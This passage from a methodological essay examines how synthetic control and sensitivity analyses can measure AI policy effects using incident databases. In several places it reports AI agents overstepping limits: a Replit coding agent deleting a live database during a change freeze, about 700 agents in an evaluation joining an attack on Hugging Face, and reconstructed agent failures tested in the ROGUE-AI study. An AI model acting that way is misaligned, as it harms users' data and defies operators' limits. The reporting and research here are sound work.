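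Constant underreporting is less of a problem. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* says that many companies have drastically underreported crashes. If a company always reports half its crashes, the weights are fitted to the halved figures, and the underreporting doesn't create a false change when the policy starts. Mengesha and colleagues similarly note that stable biases cancel in comparisons over time if the method of measurement stays fixed. The comparison becomes unreliable when a company gets better at noticing crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. A software update that improves those transmissions would make the cars look less safe.

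### News reports against mandatory reports

Few AI harms have to be reported, so researchers often use news-based databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well one of these, the AI Incident Database, tracks official figures. They compared its monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents with the monthly number of collision reports in California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report every collision within ten days.

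The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Lagging the news series by two months raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025, which Abraham and colleagues count as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.

They also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the count. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore 0.062.

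Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which puts those months in a phase that the California series never enters, so the two series could have agreed in at most 39 months. They agreed in about 13 of those, and chance would give about 8. The database also covers other states and Tesla's driver assistance, which California's testing reports leave out. So the comparison is a harsh test of news coverage, but it is still a reason for caution about using the news-based count as a measure of collisions.

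The robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its mandatory collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the news-based series, which covers all companies, recorded roughly two more incidents in the six months after the pause than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in media coverage. In terms of the formula, exposure collapsed while the share of incidents that reached the database rose. Someone with only the news-based series might conclude that the pause had backfired. The mandatory reports correctly show a fall in collisions, but they don't show that the cars had become safer, because the cars had stopped driving.

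### Dividing by miles

California also collects data on how many miles test vehicles drive, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AI Incident Database had 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count was nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

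Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate has a p-value of 0.274 and could easily be due to chance. The rate also divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. If companies drove 50 percent more miles by expanding into Arizona, and were equally safe there, the calculated rate would rise by up to 50 percent.

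Outside transport, the denominator is often a guess. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues built an index from the GitHub stars of eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every two years. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data. Adjusted for this index and for public interest in deepfakes, the level was close to the long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the denominator had just grown faster than the number of incidents. Stars show that users liked a tool but don't measure how many fake images people made with it.

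The national crash counts for cars also lack a matching denominator, because NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel.

### Before-and-after tests on incident counts

Abraham and colleagues also used the database to test whether particular events changed the number of incidents. They compared averages before and after each event without using donors, so these tests are not synthetic controls. The tests still show what conclusions such sparse data can support.

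The autonomous vehicle analysis compared the six months before and after each of 17 events and found no significant effects. The directions of the estimated changes looked almost random. Incidents increased after four of the eight events that should have reduced them. Two events in March 2018, a fatal crash involving an Uber test car and Uber's suspension of testing soon afterwards, had exactly the same estimate because monthly data can't separate them.

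For deepfakes, they tested 22 events with three months on either side. Adjusted risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 (p = 0.002) and rose by 1.77 after Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019 (p = 0.006). They conclude that platform-level rules can suppress risk, while international frameworks can't. The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Around the time of TikTok's change, the database was gaining 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each three-month window would have contained about one incident or none.

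Deepfake incidents rose slightly after the EU AI Act, but the rise was not statistically significant. The test counts from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, six months before its first bans applied, so it could hardly have shown whether those bans worked. Abraham and colleagues rightly call the deepfake tests descriptive.

### When the policy is a reporting duty

This comparison gets harder when the rule under study creates the data. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties in place as of May 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches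 and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in 2027. The EU was still amending its Act in 2026, so anyone building a data series from its reports will have to check when each duty actually began.

Suppose a company causes 40 serious incidents a quarter and the news reports 10 percent of them, so a database has 4. A new law reduces the incidents to 30 and makes 80 percent of them public, so the database has 24. If the law doesn't cover the donors and the synthetic control stays at 4, the gap is +20 records, even though the law prevented 10 incidents.

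The official reports alone don't help, because they start on the same day as the policy and leave no earlier period for fitting weights. They will be more useful for studying later policies. California's collision reports, for example, could help estimate the effect of the Cruise pause because companies had already been filing them for years.

Many of the new reports may also never become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU Act does not require the reports to be combined or published, and that the two state laws do not require public disclosure. In that case, a news-based series might continue much as before until a leak or prosecution reveals many old incidents at once.

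### What companies choose to publish

Voluntary disclosure can move a series just as far. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms the self-harm entries described, and the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A company that had never published such a figure would have looked thousands of times safer in these data.

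Counting each entry once avoids that jump but creates another distortion, because large and small incidents get equal weight. Wang and colleagues catalogued 199 suitable incidents involving AI agents, 28 of which came from companies' own evaluations. In one incident they discuss, from July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This counts as one incident, as does a single agent deleting one customer's database. The catalogue grew from 63 incidents in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents were doing more work, people were watching them more closely, and companies may have been publishing more, so we can't tell from the count alone whether agents became more dangerous.

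The choice of database also affects incident counts. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Adding the OECD source halfway through a series would therefore cause a large jump in the count. More entries don't necessarily mean more harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matches on self-harm in the OECD monitor for 2025, but only 3 individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

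News reports also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of the records. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

### Mostly zeros

Incident counts are often too small for fitting weights. The AI Incident Database had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in 128 months, with none in 57 percent of the months and never more than 4. At that rate, an average year would have 7 incidents, and a policy that halved the risk would reduce that to 3 or 4. But even with no policy, about 7 percent of years would have 3 or fewer by chance. These figures combine all companies. A single company's series would be nearly all zeros, so any donor with no incidents would fit it very well.

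Combining months into quarters would reduce the share of empty periods to about 16 percent, but would leave 43 data points instead of 128. Moving averages keep the number of points but blur the start date, because a three-month average just after a policy begins still includes two months from before it.

Late reports make the latest months look quieter than they were, which makes a recent policy look effective. Autonomous-vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the database. Abraham and colleagues correct for this delay by scaling up the latest counts. For deepfakes, they multiply the last month by as much as five, so one incident more or less can change the estimate by five. Waiting a year before analyzing the data would be more reliable.

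### Measuring the same thing twice

The best remedy is to measure the outcome with data whose collection the rule doesn't affect. Hospitals and insurers, for example, wouldn't change how they keep records because NHTSA amended its form. For harms that are very common or private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms. Surveys can ask the same question every year, though people may not want to answer questions about self-harm. Platform data are richer but come from the company under study, which can change how it classifies conversations.

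When only incident reports exist, the analyst can apply one definition to both periods. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing down who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period, before counting incidents. For the crash-reporting order, this would mean keeping only crashes that were reportable under both versions, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. The analyst would also have to remove duplicates from the older file. NHTSA publishes an identifier for this, but warns that it is sometimes missing or wrong.

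Applying a common definition to both periods leaves fewer crashes in the series and can't recover crashes that nobody reported. The definition also has to be precise because, according to NHTSA's summary, the earlier order covered crashes that "involved" a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, while the new one requires that the person was struck.

The same people or software should classify incidents from before and after the policy, ideally without knowing which period a report comes from. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team labelled the same sample of incidents and agreed only moderately about what had failed (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If a new coder or language model takes over when the policy starts, some incidents will be categorised differently only because the classifier changed.

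Exposure data help when they cover the same places and systems as the incidents. But errors in exposure distort the rate. If a company starts counting only 80 percent of its miles after a policy, its crash rate appears to rise by 25 percent.

### Rerunning old incidents on new models

Researchers can recreate incidents involving some AI systems, an option with no equivalent for cigarettes or terrorism. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI that reconstructs reported agent failures on isolated computers with synthetic data. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In the reconstruction, the agent's task is to fix a bug, and the software tests it would naturally run wipe the live data. The control is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

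Wang and colleagues run each model several times in both versions and estimate

$$\tau_M=\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{hazard present})-\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{hazard removed})$$

for each model $M$. Ordinary computer code checks whether harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account or on a journalist noticing. In terms of the three-part formula, every model faces the same situation the same number of times and every harm gets recorded. Only the harm rate can differ.

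ROGUE-AI presents 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents. Five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and at most 1 percent without it. The headline result is that the harm was reproduced in 89 percent of reconstructions, but the five models reproduced it in only 57 of the 108. Another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 more worked after changes such as adding a missing product detail or giving the agent more turns.

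A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of runs on the 63 reconstructions it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same 63. The improvement looks real, but the test left out another 30 reconstructions in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. If the filter works the same way for customers, it prevents harm, and a study of the company's safety policy should include this effect.

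This method could also supply a consistent series that reaches back before the policy, which incident databases can't. If a company's old models are still available, an analyst can run them today on the same tests as its new ones, do the same for rival companies, and fit a synthetic control to the results. Wang and colleagues report that testing a model costs between 54 cents and 47 dollars. The analyst would have to keep the set of incidents fixed, because differences between reconstructions explained 75 percent of the variation in harm and differences between models only 2 percent. Adding a few easier incidents after the policy could change measured harm more than any improvement in the models.

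A fixed set of incidents has its own bias, because companies have had time to fix failures that already made the news. New models will tend to do well on it even if they fail in new ways. Wang and colleagues have also published the reconstructions, so a company could train on them. The result can also depend on how an incident is reconstructed. When a different AI system rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred in only 6.

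The reconstructions also leave out how often people run into each hazard. A model that halves the risk of deleting a database may still delete more of them if three times as many people give it access to one. To account for this, the analyst needs exposure data from real use, which usually only the companies have.

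## How large must a break be to overturn the estimate?

Researchers studying an AI policy can rarely prove that the weights stayed exactly the same after it began. They can instead use a sensitivity analysis, which supposes that the weights changed and calculates how large that change, or break, would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If only an implausibly large break would remove the effect, the estimate is useful even though the weights may not have been exactly stable. The result depends heavily on which kinds of break the calculation allows.

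### Many sets of weights instead of one

Koo and Guo let the weights after the policy differ from the fitted ones, up to a limit the analyst chooses. They start from a property of good weights. If a synthetic control is right apart from noise, its errors before the policy should be unrelated to the donors' outcomes. So for each donor, the analyst multiplies the synthetic control's error in each period by that donor's outcome, then takes the average over all the periods before the policy. With the right weights and no noise, every one of these averages is zero. Koo and Guo keep all the weights for which no average is further from zero than a tolerance $\lambda$:

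$$\max_k\left|\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}Y_{kt}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)\right|\le\lambda .$$

Here $k$ stands for each donor in turn. The weights must still be non-negative and sum to one. Each qualifying set of weights gives a gap, and these gaps form an interval of possible effects. Koo and Guo report the point of the interval nearest zero, which they call the weight-robust effect. If the interval includes zero, the weight-robust effect is zero.

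In the running example, giving donor A a weight of $w$ makes the synthetic control miss by 8 × ($w$ − 0.75) in every period before the policy. Donor B's average outcome in those periods is 18 and donor A's is 10, so the stricter condition is B's, which requires 18 × 8 × |$w$ − 0.75| ≤ $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 36, A's weight can be anything from 0.5 to 1.

| Tolerance λ | Weight on donor A | Largest miss before the policy | Possible effects | Weight-robust effect |
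|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 18 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 1 | −4 to −2 | −2 |
| 36 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 | −5 to −1 | −1 |
| 108 | 0 to 1 | 6 | −9 to −1 | −1 |

Koo and Guo justify choosing the point nearest zero by imagining a game. The analyst names an effect, and an opponent then picks the allowed weights that minimize the analyst's score, which is the reduction in squared error from assuming the named effect instead of no effect. With $\lambda$ = 36, if the analyst names −3, the opponent can pick weights that give −1. The squared error then rises from 1 to 4, for a score of −3. Naming −1 guarantees a score of at least 1, which is more than any other answer guarantees.

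The method also handles donors that look the same in the pre-policy data. Donor C from the earlier example matched A until the policy. With C included, the interval runs from −6 to −3 even with a tolerance of zero, and the weight-robust effect is −3.

The tolerance is hard to interpret because it multiplies an error by an outcome. If every outcome in the example were 100 higher, the errors wouldn't change, but a tolerance of 36 would let A's weight move by only about 0.04 instead of 0.25. Tolerances from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. The table instead reports how badly the most extreme allowed weights would have fitted the earlier data, which is clearer.

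### What the guarantee requires

Koo and Guo prove that the weight-robust effect never has the opposite sign to the true effect or exceeds it in magnitude. Suppose the right weight on A fell to 0.6 after the policy. The untreated outcome would be 17.2 and the true effect −4.2, so reporting −1 would understate the effect but get its direction right.

The guarantee requires the true post-policy weights to be among the allowed ones. If the analyst chose a tolerance of 18 but A's weight had risen to 1, the reported effect would be −2 and the true effect −1. A result that holds under a small tolerance is therefore not much use if larger shifts are plausible.

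In this example, no tolerance brings the weight-robust effect to zero, because the treated unit's outcome in period 4 was 13 and no weighted average of the donors' 14 and 22 can be that low. If the outcome had been 15, the ordinary estimate would be −1, and raising A's weight from 0.75 to 0.875 would bring it to zero.

The estimate of at least −1 can be wrong if a shock hits only the treated unit. Suppose the policy did nothing, and an unrelated outage at the treated company lowered its outcome by 3. The untreated outcome is then 13 and the true effect is zero, but the estimate is still −1. Koo and Guo's guarantee doesn't apply because their model requires the untreated outcome after the policy to equal a weighted average of the donors plus noise that averages zero. The outage violates that requirement whatever the choice of $\lambda$.

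Two breaks that are each too small to overturn the estimate can also do so together. With a tolerance of 36, a shift in the weights alone can reduce the effect only to −1. If the analyst also allows a shock of up to 1 in either direction, which is a third the size of the gap, the possible effects run from −6 to 0. An analyst who reports only the weight-robust effect would miss this combined risk.

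### The Basque estimate

Koo and Guo applied the method to the Basque study, using 1955–69 to fit the weights and 1970–97 to estimate the average effect. They matched only on output per person, leaving out the original study's other predictors. The ordinary synthetic control gives an average loss of 890 dollars per person. The weight-robust estimate is lower, at 740 dollars, even when $\lambda$ = 0, because the method still widens the set of weights slightly to allow for sampling error. The estimated loss shrinks as the tolerance $\lambda$ rises, and reaches zero at $\lambda$ = 0.054.

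A tolerance of 0.054 is very small. The richest Spanish regions produced roughly 5,000 dollars a person in those years, so the tolerance adds room for a steady miss of only about 10 dollars. The original synthetic control missed by 14 dollars on average in the 1960s. The regions' output moved so closely together before the violence that very different blends of them fitted almost equally well, and some of those blends later did about as badly as the real Basque Country.

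Koo and Guo's 95 percent confidence intervals include zero at every tolerance they report, even $\lambda$ = 0. To calculate an interval, they add random noise to the averages behind the estimate and solve the problem again. They repeat this 500 times and combine the plausible answers. They say the wide intervals may reflect the short series and the similarity of the regions.

Terrorism may still have harmed the Basque economy. The 28-year average includes the early 1970s, before the large-scale attacks began. Matching on output alone also discards information that could rule out some of the blends. It gives Madrid a weight of 0.48, the Balearic Islands 0.31 and La Rioja 0.21, whereas the original study, which also matched on industry and schooling, put 0.85 on Catalonia. The Balearic Islands, with their tourist economy, are an odd comparison for a region of steelworks. Koo and Guo mention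 adding predictors such as industry and schooling as future work. But their result shows that the path of output before the violence can't support the estimate by itself.

In one of Koo and Guo's simulations, a weight of 0.05 moved from one donor to another when the policy began. There were 10 highly correlated donors, with 25 periods before the policy and 25 after. Conventional 95 percent intervals contained the weight-robust effect less than 90 percent of the time when it was near zero, while Koo and Guo's intervals contained it at least 95 percent of the time. However, the method is cautious enough that every true effect from −0.4 to 0.1 had a weight-robust effect of zero. The largest of these is nearly half the standard deviation of the noise in the treated unit's outcome, which was 1.

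Koo and Guo also simulated larger shifts using the Basque data, moving up to 40 percent of the Balearic Islands' weight to Catalonia and the same share of La Rioja's to Asturias. The bias of ordinary synthetic control grew with the shift. The new method recovered the weight-robust effect, but they had set $\lambda$ to the exact size of the shift, which nobody analysing a real policy would know.

### A bound based on how far the donors moved

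Zeitler and colleagues consider the kind of break that Koo and Guo leave out, in which a hidden cause affects the treated unit but none of the donors. They ask the analyst to judge whether any such cause could matter more than the causes the donors do reflect. If not, the bias is at most

$$\text{number of donors}\times\text{largest weight}\times\text{largest change in a donor's average outcome}.$$

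In the running example, each donor's average rises by 4 after the policy, so the bound is 2 × 0.75 × 4 = 6. The effect could be anywhere from −9 to +3. This range includes zero, as it should if an outage might explain the whole gap.

For California, Zeitler and colleagues used four donors, a largest weight of 0.4 and a largest change of 9.1 packs, which gives a bound of 14.65 packs after rounding. The average estimated reduction was 17.45 packs, so some reduction remains even in the worst case. For German reunification, the bound was 2,322 dollars a person and the estimated loss was 1,727 dollars, so a hidden cause could account for the whole loss.

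The largest change used in the German bound is 1,252 dollars. In principle, this is the difference between a donor's average before 1990 and its average afterwards. But output per person in rich countries rose by many thousands of dollars over those decades, so the figure probably comes from a shorter window. The formula counts steady growth shared by every country as a possible break, so full averages would give a much wider bound, and California's result might not hold under it either.

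The bound can instead be too small when the donors happen to change little. In the simulation described earlier, a hidden cause became more common after the policy and produced a bias of 0.25. When the single donor's average shifted by 0.48, the bound was 0.71, well above the bias. When the donor shifted by only 0.08, the bound fell to 0.12, less than half the bias, even though the hidden cause had changed by just as much. A chatbot company could have a serious outage in a month when nothing happened to its rivals, so the donors' movements don't reliably indicate the size of such a shock.

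### A bound from census data

Nazaret and colleagues use outside data about the people in each unit. They build on the model in which people of the same type behave alike everywhere, and measure how far the synthetic population differs from the real one. Their bound is

$$|\text{error}|\le \ell\times W_1 .$$

The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the least total movement needed to turn one population into the other, counting both how many people must change type and how different the types are. $\ell$ is the most that average behaviour can change per unit of difference between types. In the earlier example, the treated unit was half one type and half the other, but the synthetic control was three-quarters and one-quarter, so a quarter of its population would have to change type. If the types are one unit apart and their outcomes differ by 8, the error is at most $\ell W_1 = 8 \times 0.25 =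 2$, which equals the error found before.

For California, they sorted each state's population into 224 groups by age, sex and race, and estimated $\ell$ from a national survey that records people's demographics and tobacco use. They then chose weights that made the synthetic population as similar as possible to California's, without using cigarette sales. The weights were 0.32 for Texas, 0.21 for New Mexico, 0.20 for Nevada, 0.17 for Hawaii and 0.11 for the District of Columbia. California's actual sales stayed inside the error bounds before 1988 and fell outside them afterwards. This supports an effect of the tobacco programme, even though Nevada was the only donor that had also received weight in the 2010 study.

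Ignoring the early fit when choosing weights can improve later predictions. In a simulation with six groups of people of different ages, the treated group had an average age of 45. Ordinary synthetic control put a large weight on a group with an average age of 20, because its outcomes happened to be similar to the treated group's in the first 15 periods, but the two groups later diverged. Weighting by age gave more weight to a group with an average age of 50, which fitted worse at first but predicted much better later.

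The bound is valid only if the data include every relevant cause. Nazaret and colleagues tested this by treating other states as if they had adopted the programme. Colorado and Massachusetts fell outside their bounds even before 1988, so age, sex and race don't explain all the differences in smoking. The population data are also a weak point, because they appear to come from a 2016–20 survey, about three decades after the policy, and the model assumes that each state's mix of people never changed.

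Nazaret and colleagues propose a wider version to allow for missing causes. This James bound, short for "just another misspecification error", adds the synthetic control's largest error before the policy. California still falls outside it after 1988, while Colorado stays inside. Massachusetts eventually falls outside too, which makes sense because it raised tobacco taxes and expanded its own programme in 1993.

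The full James bound has a third term that nobody can calculate, and Nazaret and colleagues omit it because they expect it to be small. The term is zero if the synthetic control matches the mix of hidden causes, or if the effects of those causes on behaviour after the policy are a combination of their effects before it. The term is large if a hidden cause starts to matter only after the policy. For an AI policy, that cause could be a new product feature that affects one company's users more than its rivals', so the omitted term may well be the most important one.

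### Setting the limit with placebo errors

Ferguson and Ross (2020), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, use placebo tests on the donors to limit how far the weights can be from the fitted ones. They assume that the treated unit's synthetic control has no more error than a donor's had after the policy, and calculate the range of effects over all weights within that limit.

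In the simplest version, the weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. The range is then the gap plus or minus the donor's placebo error, widened because the placebo had one fewer donor. The extra width is about 1 percent with 38 donors of similar size and about 15 percent with four.

Two states in the tobacco data show why a good fit isn't enough. Synthetic Virginia fitted well before 1989 but predicted sales in 2000 poorly. Another set of weights would have fitted the early years almost as well and predicted 2000 exactly, so the early data weren't enough to pick the right weights. In Delaware, something changed that no set of weights could reproduce while still fitting the early years, much like the outage in the running example.

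Ferguson and Ross count the donors whose placebo errors are too small to explain away the effect. They find 36 of 38 for California's sales in 2000 and 14 of 16 for German reunification. For the Mariel boatlift, an error typical of the other cities would remove the supposed fall in low wages in Miami, so that estimate has little support.

Ferguson and Ross find the German result fairly robust, while Zeitler and colleagues find that it could be entirely due to bias. They agree on the data but limit the possible bias differently. Ferguson and Ross use the method's errors in predicting other countries (the placebo errors), while Zeitler and colleagues use a worst case in which a hidden cause matters as much as the most influential donor. The placebo errors seem the better guide to an ordinary mistake because they are actual mistakes by the same method, but they can't limit the size of a shock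 peculiar to Germany in 1990.

Ferguson and Ross set aside shocks that affect only the treated unit, saying that analysts must use their knowledge of the subject to rule them out. In practice, though, their range allows for such a shock if it is no larger than the errors among the donors. Negative weights can produce an outcome of 13 from donors at 14 and 22, but Koo and Guo's weights can't.

They also show that the usual leave-one-out check is a poor substitute for a sensitivity analysis. In the tobacco data, the true outcome lay outside the range of leave-one-out predictions for 29 of the 38 donors. An analyst who drops each donor in turn and gets similar answers may think the range covers most of the uncertainty, when it usually doesn't.

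### Choosing a tolerance for an AI policy

Any of these methods can make an estimate look robust if the assumed limit on the break's size is small enough, so researchers need to justify the limit. A company's past releases are a natural basis for setting it, because the synthetic control has to stay accurate through the ordinary releases that would have happened without the rule.

The analyst could estimate a tolerance from an earlier release that no rule prompted, fitting the weights separately to the data before and after it. Putting the later weights and the earlier data into Koo and Guo's formula gives the tolerance needed to cover that shift in weights. If A's weight fell from 0.75 to 0.65 after the earlier release, and the donors' earlier outcomes were as in the running example, the tolerance would be 144 × 0.1 = 14.4. With that tolerance, the new rule's possible effects would range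 from −3.8 to −2.2.

Frequent releases leave little data between them for refitting the weights. Weights fitted to five monthly figures would change a lot through noise alone, so the tolerance might be too wide for any effect to exceed it. Keeping the original weights and recording how far the synthetic control drifted from the actual outcome after each past release is often easier. If it regularly drifted by 3 when there was no new rule, a gap of −3 after a rule is very weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

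Breaks at ordinary past releases may also understate the size of a break at a policy date. Governments often pass rules after a scandal or a sudden jump in what models can do, and the same events can change how people use a system. The analyst should include any past scandals among the test dates.

Placebo errors from rival companies can help set a limit on the size of the break, but there are few rivals. With four rivals that are as hard to predict as the treated company, the treated company's error would exceed the largest rival error one time in five. This would happen more often for a company that changes its products unusually fast.

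Outside evidence is most useful for bounding the error from one specific problem. Suppose a survey shows that the share of teenagers among a chatbot's users changed by at most 5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the rule, and that teenagers have 8 more harmful incidents per million conversations than adults. If the donors' users didn't change, the error from this source is at most 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 incidents per million conversations. This applies Nazaret and colleagues' calculation to a change over time. An audit of incident reports could similarly bound the error from recording, and traffic figures could bound the error from spillover.

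The analyst can then add the limits together. Suppose the outcome in the running example is incidents per million conversations, and past releases justify a tolerance of 14.4, which leaves a reduction of at least 2.2. If changes in recording could account for another 0.8, unshared shocks for 1 and spillover for nothing, the reduction could be as small as 2.2 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The rule still appears to have reduced harm, though perhaps by very little. This test is severe because it assumes that every error is as large as its limit allows and that all of them exaggerate the reduction. The analyst should set the limits before seeing the later data, because a small change in any of them could determine whether the rule still appears to have reduced harm.

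Someone who can't defend a particular limit on the size of a break can still report how large a break would remove the effect and compare it with something familiar. A break no larger than the synthetic EU's usual error before the proposal would probably remove the AI Act's estimated effect on patents. The estimate for "delve" is much more robust, since spillover could account for all of it only if ChatGPT had made the neutral donor words much rarer.
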